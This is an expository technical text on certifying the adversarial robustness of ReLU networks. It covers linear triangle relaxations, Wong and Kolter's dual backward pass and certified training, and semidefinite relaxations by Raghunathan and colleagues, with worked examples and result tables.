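Suppose that $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1. In the feature-deletion problem of Globerson and Roweis, allowing fractions in this way left the optimum unchanged. For ReLUs it can raise the maximum. Eliminating $a$ from the four conditions leaves

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - \ell)}{u - \ell} .$$

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners $(\ell, 0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, which is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The triangle relaxation uses them for every unstable neuron, one whose input can be negative or positive within the perturbation set. The other neurons need no relaxation, because $z = \hat z$ if $\ell \ge 0$, and $z = 0$ if $u \le 0$. Together with the layer equations $\hat z_{i+1} = W_iz_i + b_i$ and the limits on the input, the inequalities form a linear program whose maximum is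 an upper bound on the margin.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used this program inside an exact verifier called Planet. Planet fixes the phases of more and more units and solves the relaxed program before each new choice. If the program has no solution, Planet can skip every combination that extends the phases it has fixed. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), this relaxation is tighter than the one in Reluplex.

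The triangles require values for $\ell$ and $u$. Ehlers first computes them by interval arithmetic, which separately adds up the smallest and the largest values that each term in a sum can take. He then minimizes and maximizes each unit's value in the relaxed program. This gives tighter intervals and therefore smaller triangles, which he can use to repeat the procedure.

In the example, the inputs of both hidden units range from $-2$ to 2, so the upper edge of each triangle is $z_i \le \tfrac12\hat z_i + 1$. Adding the two inequalities gives

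$$z_1 + z_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(\hat z_1 + \hat z_2) + 2 \;=\; \tilde x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3 .$$

The linear program reaches this value at $\tilde x = (1,0)$ with $z_1 = z_2 = 1.5$, although the network computes $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ there. The upper bound on the margin is $3 - 2.7 = +0.3$, so the program cannot certify the input, even though the input is robust. Interval arithmetic bounds $z_1 + z_2$ by 4, and a semidefinite relaxation bounds it by about 2.41, which is low enough to certify the input.

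The triangle is the tightest convex description of a single unit, so the bound is loose because the relaxation treats the two units separately. The first unit reaches its largest value only at $\tilde x = (1,1)$, where the second has input 0 and output 0, but the second triangle still allows $z_2 = 1$ there. For a general $\varepsilon$, the true maximum of $z_1 + z_2$ is $2\varepsilon$ and the linear bound is $3\varepsilon$. The input is therefore robust for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.35, but the linear program certifies it only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.9.

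### The dual as a backward pass

Training against this bound requires recomputing it for every image and wrong class each time the weights change. MNIST has 60,000 training images in ten classes, so 100 passes over the data would take 54 million linear programs, not counting those for the intervals. In a paper posted in November 2017 and presented at the ICML conference in 2018, Wong and Kolter avoid solving any of them. They obtain a feasible dual solution from one backward pass through the network, and by weak duality its value is a valid bound.

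The pass carries a multiplier for each unit from the scores back to the input. It starts with the vector $\nu_k$, which has a 1 for the wrong class $j$, a $-1$ for the right class $y$ and zeros elsewhere, so that the margin equals $\nu_k^\top \hat z_k$. Going back through a linear layer is exact:

$$\nu_{i+1}^\top \hat z_{i+1} = \hat\nu_i^\top z_i + \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i, \qquad \hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1} .$$

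At a ReLU, the pass has to replace $\hat\nu z$ by an upper bound that is linear in the unit's input $\hat z$. The bound has the form $\nu\hat z$ plus a constant:

| Unit | New multiplier $\nu$ | Constant | Inequality used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inactive | $0$ | $0$ | $z = 0$ |
| Always active | $\hat\nu$ | $0$ | $z = \hat z$ |
| Unstable, $\hat\nu \ge 0$ | $\frac{u}{u-\ell}\,\hat\nu$ | $-\ell\nu$ | upper edge of the triangle |
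| Unstable, $\hat\nu < 0$ | $\alpha\hat\nu$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$ | $0$ | $z \ge \alpha\hat z$, a mixture of the two lower edges |

When the pass reaches the input, the margin has a linear upper bound with coefficients $\hat\nu_1$, and the worst perturbation raises that by $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$, just as for a linear classifier. Adding everything up gives

$$m_j(\tilde x) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;+\; \hat\nu_1^\top x \;+\; \varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;-\; \sum_{i=2}^{k-1} \sum_{s \text{ unstable}} \ell_{i,s}\,[\nu_{i,s}]_+ ,$$

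where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. With their reversed sign convention, Wong and Kolter's objective $J$ is minus the right-hand side.

The first term collects the biases, the second is the contribution of the clean input, and the third is the effect of the worst perturbation on the linear upper bound. The last term comes from the relaxation and loosens the bound. Each unstable unit with a positive multiplier adds $|\ell|\nu$ to this term, so a unit that can fall far below zero adds more. If no unit is unstable, the term vanishes and the bound is exact.

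Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, also multiplies by transposed weight matrices and by 1 or 0 at each ReLU. The pass differs from it only at unstable units.

In the example, the output multiplier is 1, so each hidden unit receives $\hat\nu = 1$. Both units are unstable with slope $2/(2+2) = 0.5$, so both their multipliers are 0.5. The multipliers at the inputs are then $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ for the first and $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for the second. The bias term is $-2.7$, the clean input contributes 0, the perturbation adds $1 + 0 = 1$, and the relaxation adds $2\cdot0.5 + 2\cdot0.5 = 2$. The total is $+0.3$, which corresponds to the bound of 3 on $z_1 + z_2$ and is the optimum of the linear program, found in one backward pass.

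### The free variable at unstable units

Both hidden multipliers in the example are positive, so $\alpha$ does not appear. In larger networks many multipliers are negative, and each one requires a choice of $\alpha$. Wong and Kolter show that the best choice gives the optimal value of the linear program, but they set $\alpha = u/(u-\ell)$ at every unstable unit instead of searching for it.

This can make the bound worse. For a network with the margin $-\max(\tilde x, 0) - 0.5$, where $x = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the unit's input ranges from $-1$ to 3 and the formula gives $\alpha = 0.75$. The bound $-z \le -0.75\,\hat z$ is largest at $\hat z = -1$, so the bound on the margin is $0.75 - 0.5 = +0.25$. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is $-0.5$, the exact worst case. Later verifiers recover this kind of loss by optimizing $\alpha$.

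Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes the effect geometrically. When the upper and lower lines have the same slope, the region between them is a parallelogram that contains the triangle. The parallelogram's height is $-u\ell/(u-\ell)$, which is 1 for the units in the two-neuron example. Tang bounds the total error of such methods in terms of these heights and finds that it can depend heavily on the trained network.

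The fixed slope lets a single backward pass yield both an upper and a lower bound. An unstable unit now scales positive and negative multipliers by the same number, so the entire pass is linear, and reversing the signs of the initial multipliers reverses the signs of all the others.

### Computing the intervals layer by layer

The pass requires $\ell$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, and Wong and Kolter compute them with the same method. In the first hidden layer, the input of unit $s$ is a linear function of the image, so its limits are exactly

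$$(W_1x + b_1)_s \pm \varepsilon\|w_s\|_1 ,$$

where $w_s$ is row $s$ of $W_1$. These limits show which units in that layer are unstable. The method then treats each unit of the second hidden layer as if it were the output of a shorter network, and a backward pass gives its limits. It continues in this way up to the scores.

On a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the first score could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85. The relaxation's bounds were close to this range, while interval arithmetic gave $-11.68$ to 13.47. As $\varepsilon$ grew, more units became unstable and the relaxation got much looser.

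Interval arithmetic sometimes gives a tighter bound. Suppose another layer of the two-neuron network took $z_1 + z_2$ as its input. The true range is $[0,2]$, the backward pass with fixed slopes gives $[-1,3]$, and interval arithmetic gives $[0,4]$. The backward pass would treat the next ReLU as unstable although it can never receive a negative input. Tang's algorithm avoids this by intersecting the two intervals, which gives $[0,3]$.

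Most of the computation goes into finding the intervals. Wong and Kolter must send one vector through the network for each input dimension, 784 for an MNIST image, and another for each unstable unit.

### Training on the bound

A bound on every margin also bounds the training loss. Wong and Kolter's theorem covers losses that increase with each margin and do not change when the same constant is added to all scores, such as the cross-entropy loss common in classification. Subtract the right class's score from every score. The loss stays the same, and the scores are now the margins, with a zero for the right class. Replacing each margin by its upper bound $-J_j$ can only increase the loss, so

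$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \Delta),\, y\big) \;\le\; L(-J,\, y) .$$

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^m)$. In the two-neuron example, this loss is 0.07 at the clean input and 0.40 at the worst perturbation, and the theorem gives an upper bound of 0.85. With more classes, combining the separate worst cases can loosen the bound further, as it does for linear classifiers.

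Training minimizes the sum of these bounds over the weights. Duality makes the inner problem easy to bound, but the outer problem is still nonconvex, whereas the robust counterpart of a linear constraint is convex. The weights of different layers multiply each other, as in ordinary training, and the intervals and slopes also depend on the weights. Gradient descent may therefore stop at poor weights. In Wong and Kolter's experiments, training on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ from the start failed to converge for some random initial weights. These runs converged when $\varepsilon$ started at $0.05$ and gradually increased.

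The certificates remain valid even if training goes poorly, because the bound holds for any weights. Their validity also doesn't depend on how well the network generalizes, because a verifier computes a new certificate for each test image. For an image with no known label, the verifier can check whether the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball. If it does, an attacker can't have produced the image by moving a correctly classified image by at most $\varepsilon$ to change its predicted class. This test never misses such an attack, but it flags some harmless images.

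### The first results

Wong and Kolter trained a small convolutional network, with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units, on three image datasets. For a fourth dataset, on human activity recognition, they used a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. The table compares ordinary training with training on the bound. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss and returns it to the ball. Certified error is 100% minus certified accuracy.

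| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | on the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | on the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
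| Human activity | 0.05 | on the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | on the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The SVHN figures above are uncertain. They come from the paper's table, but its text gives a certified error of 42.09% and an error under PGD of 34.52%.

On MNIST, the true robust error of the network trained on the bound lies between 4.11% and 5.82%, so the bound overstates the error by at most 1.71 percentage points. The same relaxation certifies none of the images for the ordinary network. PGD fools that network on most images, so a tighter bound could have certified at most the remaining minority.

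Training on the bound also makes the bound tighter by changing the network. Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for comparison and found that the bound from their backward pass was very close to the optimum on the trained network, much closer than on random or ordinarily trained networks. Few units remained unstable, and in the third layer about 90% were always inactive. Many convolutional filters became sparse, and some were all zeros. This training raised clean error, which more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST.

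Training the MNIST network took about five hours for 100 passes over the data on one GPU and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Random projections and larger networks

The computation needed for the intervals grows with the square of the number of hidden units in the worst case. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reduced this to linear growth by estimating the norms in the bound instead of computing them. For example, the $\ell_1$ norm of $(3,-4)$ is 7. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are independent draws from the standard Cauchy distribution, then $3R_1 - 4R_2$ has the same distribution as 7 times a standard Cauchy number. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has median 1, so the median of $|3R_1 - 4R_2|$ over many draws is close to 7.

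For a whole network, Wong and colleagues send a fixed number of random vectors, usually 50, through the linear dual network and take medians, instead of sending one vector for each input and each unstable unit. The relaxation term requires the positive part of each multiplier, which they obtain from $[\nu]_+ = (|\nu| + \nu)/2$. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 hidden units, but the estimate still worked with 4.2 million.

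An estimated norm can be too small, so it does not prove anything about an image. Wong and colleagues use it only in training. At test time they compute the exact bound, which takes less memory than in training because the computer does not have to store gradients.

They also extended the method beyond sequences of linear layers and ReLUs. As in the Fenchel approach to nonlinear robust constraints, each operation in the network has a conjugate function, and an upper bound on the conjugate gives one layer of the dual network. A program can then assemble the dual automatically. Residual connections, which let a signal skip some layers, also appear in the dual network, but in the opposite direction. Batch normalization, a common aid to training, can be included too, but it tends to loosen the bound because it centres the units' inputs around zero, where the units are unstable.

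The table gives results for single networks. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so random guessing has an error of 90%.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Network | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small, trained on exact norms | 1.26% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | small | 38.91% | 52.75% |
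| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | large | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | residual | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | small | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | large | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | residual | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The network in the first row has the same architecture and the same kind of bound as Wong and Kolter's network with 5.82% certified error, so the improvement to 4.48% probably comes from a better training schedule. The random estimates raised certified error by about half a percentage point on the small network, but their speed made the larger networks practical to train. The residual network for CIFAR-10 had 107,496 hidden units and took 1,685 seconds per pass over the data, or about 28 hours for the full 60 passes of training.

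Dvijotham and colleagues had achieved the previous best certified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which was 80%. The results were much weaker at 8/255, where the residual network misclassified 71% of the images without any attack, while the best classifier trained without certificates had an error of 53% under the attacks known at the time. Later training methods certified considerably more images.

The large network did worse than the small one at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the term $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$, which penalizes the weights like a regularizer and becomes stronger as $\varepsilon$ grows. It sets many weights to zero, so the large network's extra capacity goes unused.

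A cascade adds capacity by training a sequence of networks, each learning only from the images that the earlier ones cannot certify. The first network that certifies a test image determines its class. With cascades, the reported certified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from 46.11% to 36.41%, and the lowest on MNIST at 0.1 was 3.13%.

However, these figures do not bound the cascade's error under attack. Suppose the first network certifies a clean image $x$, and an attacker changes it to $\tilde x$ within the ball. The first network still assigns $\tilde x$ to the right class, but it may be unable to certify $\tilde x$, because the ball around $\tilde x$ extends beyond the ball around $x$. If so, the cascade passes $\tilde x$ to the second network, which may certify a wrong class. The second network never trained on images like $x$, because the first had already certified them.

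## 2018: semidefinite bounds on the worst case

The triangle relaxation is loose because it bounds each hidden unit separately. In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published two semidefinite relaxations that bound the units together. The January method, here called the gradient relaxation, bounds how steeply the margin can rise in a network with one hidden layer. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, published in November, relaxes the ReLU equations themselves and applies to networks of any depth. Its method is here called the activation relaxation.

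### A bound on the gradient

Let a network have $d$ inputs, $n$ hidden units and the margin $m(\tilde x) = v^\top \max(W\tilde x, 0)$, where $v$ is the wrong class's output weights minus the right class's. If the margin were linear, a perturbation could raise it by at most $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient. The gradient of a ReLU network varies from point to point, so the gradient relaxation uses the largest norm in the ball and then bounds that norm in two further steps:

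$$\begin{aligned}
m(\tilde x) &\le m(x) + \varepsilon \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \|\nabla m(x')\|_1 \\
&\le m(x) + \varepsilon \max_{s \in [0,1]^n} \|W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s\|_1 \\
&\le m(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{4} \max\{\langle M, P\rangle : P \succeq 0,\; P_{ii} \le 1\} .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\langle M, P\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the next subsection constructs $M$.

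The first inequality comes from adding up the gradient along the straight line from $x$ to $\tilde x$. It is exact only if the margin rises at the steepest rate all the way. Take the margin $\max(\tilde x, 0)$ with $x = -0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The true maximum is 0.1, but the slope is 1 at the end of the interval, so the bound is 1. (The gradient does not exist at the kink of a ReLU. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, cover this case by noting that the output of a ReLU always changes by some multiple, between 0 and 1, of the change in its input.)

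For the second inequality, the gradient at any point is $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s_i$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The maximization allows every $s$ in the box, including combinations that no input can produce. The margin $\max(\tilde x,0) - \max(-\tilde x,0)$ equals $\tilde x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The two units are never active together, but the maximization still allows $s = (1,1)$, which gives a slope of 2.

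After this step the maximum depends only on the weights, so one program for each pair of classes covers every image and every $\varepsilon$. The linear relaxation, by contrast, needs a new program for each image. But a steep slope far from any real image loosens the semidefinite bound for every image.

With the $\ell_1$ norm written as a maximum over a box, the quantity in the second line is the value of a quadratic program,

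$$\max \{\, t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s \;:\; s \in [0,1]^n,\; t \in [-1,1]^d \,\} .$$

It is not convex, because $s$ and $t$ multiply each other, and Wang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard.

### From signs to unit vectors

To put all variables on the same scale, substitute $s = \tfrac12(\mathbf 1 + r)$ with $r \in [-1,1]^n$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The objective becomes $\tfrac12 t^\top W^\top v + \tfrac12 t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, r$. Stack the variables as $y = (1, t, r)$, a vector of length $D = d + n + 1$. The objective is then $\tfrac14 y^\top M y$ with

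$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & v^\top W & 0 \\ W^\top v & 0 & W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v) \\ 0 & \mathrm{diag}(v)\, W & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The constant 1 multiplies the block for $t$ because the substitution shifted $s$. In the matrix printed in the January paper, the constant multiplies the other block, which would be correct if the substitution had shifted $t$ instead. The printed matrix can give a bound that is too low. For the margin $\max(\tilde x_1 - \tilde x_2, 0)$ with $x = (0,0)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, it gives 1, although the margin reaches 2 at $(1,-1)$. The matrix above gives 2. Wang and colleagues restate the program with the constant in the correct block.

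The objective is linear in each entry of $t$ and $r$ separately, so some optimal solution has entries that are all 1 or $-1$. This makes the problem resemble MAXCUT, the link-cutting problem of earlier sections. Goemans and Williamson relaxed MAXCUT in their 1995 paper *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, replacing each sign with a unit vector and each product of signs with an inner product. These inner products form the matrix $X$ of the opening section. For the three linked computers in that section, the best vectors point 120° apart.

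Goemans and Williamson proved that the largest cut is at least 0.878 times their bound. Their proof requires nonnegative weights on the links, so it does not cover $M$, which can have negative entries. Wang and colleagues use Grothendieck's inequality to show that the third step increases the maximum by a factor of less than 1.783. On a network with 16 hidden units trained on MNIST, the semidefinite value was 185.18 and the exact maximum, found by trying every $s$, was 175.24, so the step added 6%.

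In the two-neuron example of the previous section, the quantity to bound is $z_1 + z_2$, with $x = (0,0)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Let $e$ be the unit vector that replaces the constant 1. The best vectors for $t_1$ and $t_2$ point in the same direction as whatever they multiply, which leaves

$$\tfrac12\big(\|2e + r_1 + r_2\| + \|r_1 - r_2\|\big) .$$

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ can only be $e$ or $-e$, the largest value is 2, which is the true maximum, so the first two inequalities are tight here. If they can be any unit vectors, the maximum rises to $1 + \sqrt2$, about 2.41, reached when they lie 45° to either side of $e$. The margin is therefore at most $2.41 - 2.7 = -0.29$, which certifies the input. The linear bound of 3 could not certify it.

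### Training with the eigenvalue dual

Solving a semidefinite program after every change to the weights would be too slow for training. Duality gives a cheaper bound. For any vector $c$ and any feasible $P$,

$$\langle M, P\rangle = \langle M - \mathrm{diag}(c), P\rangle + \sum_i c_i P_{ii} \;\le\; D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_i \max(c_i, 0) ,$$

where $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The first term is at most $\lambda^+_{\max}$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $P$, and that sum is at most $D$. The second term uses $0 \le P_{ii} \le 1$. Slater's condition holds, since half the identity matrix satisfies every constraint strictly, so the best $c$ gives exactly the semidefinite optimum.

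In the two-neuron example, $D = 5$. Setting $c = 0$ gives a bound of $5\sqrt6/4$, about 3.06, which is worse than the linear bound. With $c = (2,\, 3.5,\, 1.5,\, 1.5,\, 1.5)$, in the order $1, t_1, t_2, r_1, r_2$, no eigenvalue is positive and the bound is $10/4 = 2.5$. This is enough to certify the input, though it is not the best bound.

Raghunathan and colleagues add the right-hand side to the training loss as a penalty, with one vector $c^{ij}$ for each pair of classes:

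$$\min_{W,V,c} \;\sum_{\text{images}} \text{loss} \;+\; \sum_{i \ne j} \lambda^{ij} \Big[ D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M^{ij} - \mathrm{diag}(c^{ij})\big) + \sum_k \max(c^{ij}_k, 0) \Big] .$$

The matrix $V$ holds the output weights, and the coefficients $\lambda^{ij}$ set the strength of each penalty. Gradient descent updates $c$ together with the weights. After an update, $c$ is usually not optimal for the new weights, but the inequality holds for every $M$ and $c$, so the current values give a valid bound at every step of training without running a solver. In the January experiments, this bound ended up very close to the fully solved semidefinite optimum.

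Computing the gradient of the largest eigenvalue requires only the corresponding eigenvector, which the Lanczos algorithm, a standard iterative method, finds quickly. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but each update picks one class at random and uses only the nine pairs that include it. A certificate requires an accurate eigenvalue, because an estimate that is too low would invalidate the bound. As with the linear bound, the outer problem remains nonconvex.

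With 500 hidden units, the trained network had a clean error of 4.2% on MNIST and a certified error of 35% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, meaning that no attack of that size could raise its error above 35%. It misclassified about 15% of test images under the PGD attack. Two other networks, trained with penalties on the Frobenius or spectral norm of the weights, had errors above 35% under the same attack.

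Solving the 45 semidefinite programs for a network trained by another method took about eight hours in total. After that, certifying an image requires only its clean margins. But the bounds were too loose to be useful, even for an adversarially trained network that PGD fooled on only 11% of images.

Raghunathan and colleagues attributed most of their network's shortfall against the best larger networks to its single hidden layer rather than to the bound, because its error under attack was similar to that of the adversarially trained network. That comparison does not explain the gap on their own network between the 15% error under attack and the 35% certified error. Most of that gap came from looseness in the gradient relaxation, since the activation relaxation later certified an error of 20% for the same network on a sample of 1,000 test images.

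### The ReLU as three constraints

The activation relaxation starts from an exact description of a ReLU with input $\hat z$ and output $z$:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z(z - \hat z) = 0 .$$

The equation makes $z$ either 0 or $\hat z$, and the inequalities force $z$ to be the larger of the two. An input limit $l \le \tilde x \le u$ can also be written as a quadratic constraint, $\tilde x^2 \le (l+u)\tilde x - lu$. The inner problem is now a quadratic program with the same optimal value as before, and it is just as hard to solve.

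Next, collect 1, the inputs and the hidden outputs in one vector, and let $P$ be the matrix of all products of two of its entries. Write $P[ab]$ for the entry that holds the product $ab$, and $P[a]$ for the entry that holds $a$ times 1. Every constraint is linear in these entries, and for one hidden layer the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_P \;\; & \textstyle\sum_i v_i P[z_i] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & P[z_i] \ge 0, \quad P[z_i] \ge \textstyle\sum_j W_{ij} P[x_j], \quad P[z_i^2] = \sum_j W_{ij} P[x_j z_i], \\
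& P[x_j^2] \le (l_j + u_j) P[x_j] - l_j u_j, \quad P[1] = 1, \quad P \succeq 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

As in the three-computer example, the program drops the condition that $P$ has rank one, and the bound is exact if the solution has rank one anyway. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which this happens for a single layer.

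For a deeper network, $P$ covers the outputs of every layer, and each layer contributes the same ReLU constraints. Interval arithmetic supplies limits $l$ and $u$ for the hidden layers. The bound would be valid without these limits, but in the November experiments it failed on more than 90% of the test images without them.

### Vectors instead of numbers

A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors, so the relaxation replaces each quantity with a vector. The quantity's value is that vector's inner product with the unit vector $e$. In a rank-one solution, every vector lies on the line through $e$. In other solutions, some vectors also have a component perpendicular to $e$, which makes them longer without changing the quantities' values.

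The input constraint confines the vector $\vec x$ to a ball with centre $\tfrac12(l+u)e$ and radius $\tfrac12(u-l)$. The equation $z(z - \hat z) = 0$ makes $\vec z$ perpendicular to $\vec z - \vec{\hat z}$. Since the angle in a semicircle is a right angle, $\vec z$ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec{\hat z}$. The point of this sphere farthest in the direction of $e$ gives

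$$z \le \tfrac12\big(\hat z + \|\vec{\hat z}\|\big) .$$

If $\vec{\hat z}$ lies on the line through $e$, the right-hand side is $\tfrac12(\hat z + |\hat z|)$, which is the ReLU itself. For a fixed $\hat z$, the bound gets looser as the vector gets longer, which is why limits on the hidden layers help so much.

For a single unit whose input lies in $[l,u]$, the ball constraint limits the length, and the bound becomes

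$$z \le \tfrac12\Big(\hat z + \sqrt{(l+u)\hat z - lu}\Big) .$$

This concave curve passes through $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$, the ends of the triangle's upper edge, so it never goes below that edge. For the interval $[-1,3]$ and $\hat z = 0$, the curve allows outputs up to 0.87 and the triangle up to 0.75. The curve and the edge coincide only if $l = -u$. The linear relaxation is therefore at least as tight for one neuron, which also follows from the triangle being the convex hull of the ReLU's graph on $[l,u]$.

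With several neurons, the lengths of their vectors depend on each other. In the two-neuron example, $\vec{\hat z}_1 = \vec x_1 + \vec x_2$ and $\vec{\hat z}_2 = \vec x_1 - \vec x_2$, and neither $\vec x_1$ nor $\vec x_2$ is longer than 1. Adding the bounds for the two units gives

$$z_1 + z_2 \;\le\; \tilde x_1 + \tfrac12\big(\|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\| + \|\vec x_1 - \vec x_2\|\big) .$$

By the parallelogram law, the squares of the two lengths add up to $2\|\vec x_1\|^2 + 2\|\vec x_2\|^2$, which is at most 4. The lengths therefore add up to at most $2\sqrt2$, and the bound is $1 + \sqrt2$. The program reaches this value when $\vec x_1 = e$ and $\vec x_2$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $e$. Each length can be 2 on its own, and if both could be 2 at once, the bound would be $\tilde x_1 + 2$, the same as the linear one.

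For general $\varepsilon$, the bound is $(1+\sqrt2)\varepsilon$. It certifies the input for $\varepsilon$ below 1.12, while the linear program certifies it only below 0.9. The true limit is 1.35. The gradient relaxation gives the same value here because the parallelogram law also limits $r_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 - r_2$, but the two relaxations differ on other networks. The table compares upper bounds for three small networks, all with $\varepsilon = 1$.

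| | $z_1 + z_2$ in the two-neuron example | $\max(\tilde x,0)$ with $x = -0.9$ | $\max(\tilde x,0) - \max(-\tilde x,0)$ with $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Largest gradient in the ball | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic program for the gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient relaxation | 2.41 | 1 | 2 |
| Linear program with triangles | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Activation relaxation | 2.41 | 0.28 | 1 |

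The middle column shows that the activation relaxation can be looser than the linear program. According to *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022), Batten and colleagues responded in 2021 by adding the triangle's upper edge to the semidefinite program. *(DNN)^2* (2026) tightens the program by also requiring products of nonnegative quantities to be nonnegative.

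### A gap that grows with the dimension

The advantage is modest on the two-neuron example but can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a random network in which each entry of $W$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, every output weight is 1, $x = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The linear bound is at least $\tfrac12 nd$. With high probability, the bound from the activation relaxation is at most a constant times $n\sqrt d + d\sqrt n$. If $n = d$, the ratio of the first bound to the second grows like $\sqrt d$.

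In the linear half of the proof, the input of each hidden unit can range from $-d$ to $d$ at $\tilde x = 0$, so the triangle relaxation allows an output of $d/2$ for all $n$ units at once. The other half shows that the semidefinite bound never exceeds $\sqrt d\,\|W\|_2\,\|v\|_2$, where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $W$. This singular value is roughly $\sqrt n + \sqrt d$ when the entries of $W$ are random signs.

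With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the linear bound is at least 196,000, and the semidefinite bound is at most about 32,000. Giving each input the sign of the sum of its weights typically achieves a value of at least 14,000, so the semidefinite bound has the same order of magnitude as the true maximum.

The separation is better evidence that the linear relaxation is weak than that the semidefinite one is strong, because the formula $\sqrt d\,\|W\|_2\,\|v\|_2$ is also a valid bound and is tighter than the linear program's bound by the same factor. But on the two-neuron example the formula gives 2.83, which is too large to certify the input. Trained weights are also not random, so only experiments can show how large the gap is in practice.

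### Networks trained for other purposes

The November experiments used three MNIST networks, none trained against the activation relaxation. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 units, one trained on the gradient relaxation and the other by Wong and Kolter's method. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained with PGD adversarial training. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that the network misclassified under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the share that each method failed to certify at the same $\varepsilon$.

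| | Trained on the gradient relaxation | Trained on the linear bound | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under PGD | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Certified error, activation relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Certified error, linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Certified error, gradient relaxation | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The gradient relaxation and the linear program each worked only on the network trained for it. The linear program failed on the network trained on the gradient relaxation because a typical image left 75% of that network's hidden units unstable, compared with 20% in the network trained on the linear bound. The activation relaxation gave useful certificates for all three networks, and it certified slightly more images than the linear program even on the network trained for the linear bound.

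The 100% in the last column is partly due to interval arithmetic. Both methods used limits from it for the deeper network, and a linear program with tighter limits might have done better. Interval arithmetic is exact for networks with one hidden layer, so the comparison is fair for those networks.

The gap between 9% and 18% on the adversarially trained network may not be entirely due to looseness in the bound. After the PGD attack, the correct class still led the closest wrong class by an average of 4.5 on certified images but only 1.2 on uncertified ones, so stronger attacks might fool the network on some of the uncertified images.

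Tjeng and Tedrake's mixed-integer solver, which is exact when it finishes, certified an error of 30% on the network trained on the gradient relaxation. The solver presumably ran out of time on some images, since a completed exact search cannot do worse than a relaxation on the same images. It could, however, handle convolutional networks that were too large for the semidefinite solvers of the time, with certified errors of 4.4% for one trained by Wong and Kolter's method and 7.2% for one trained against PGD.

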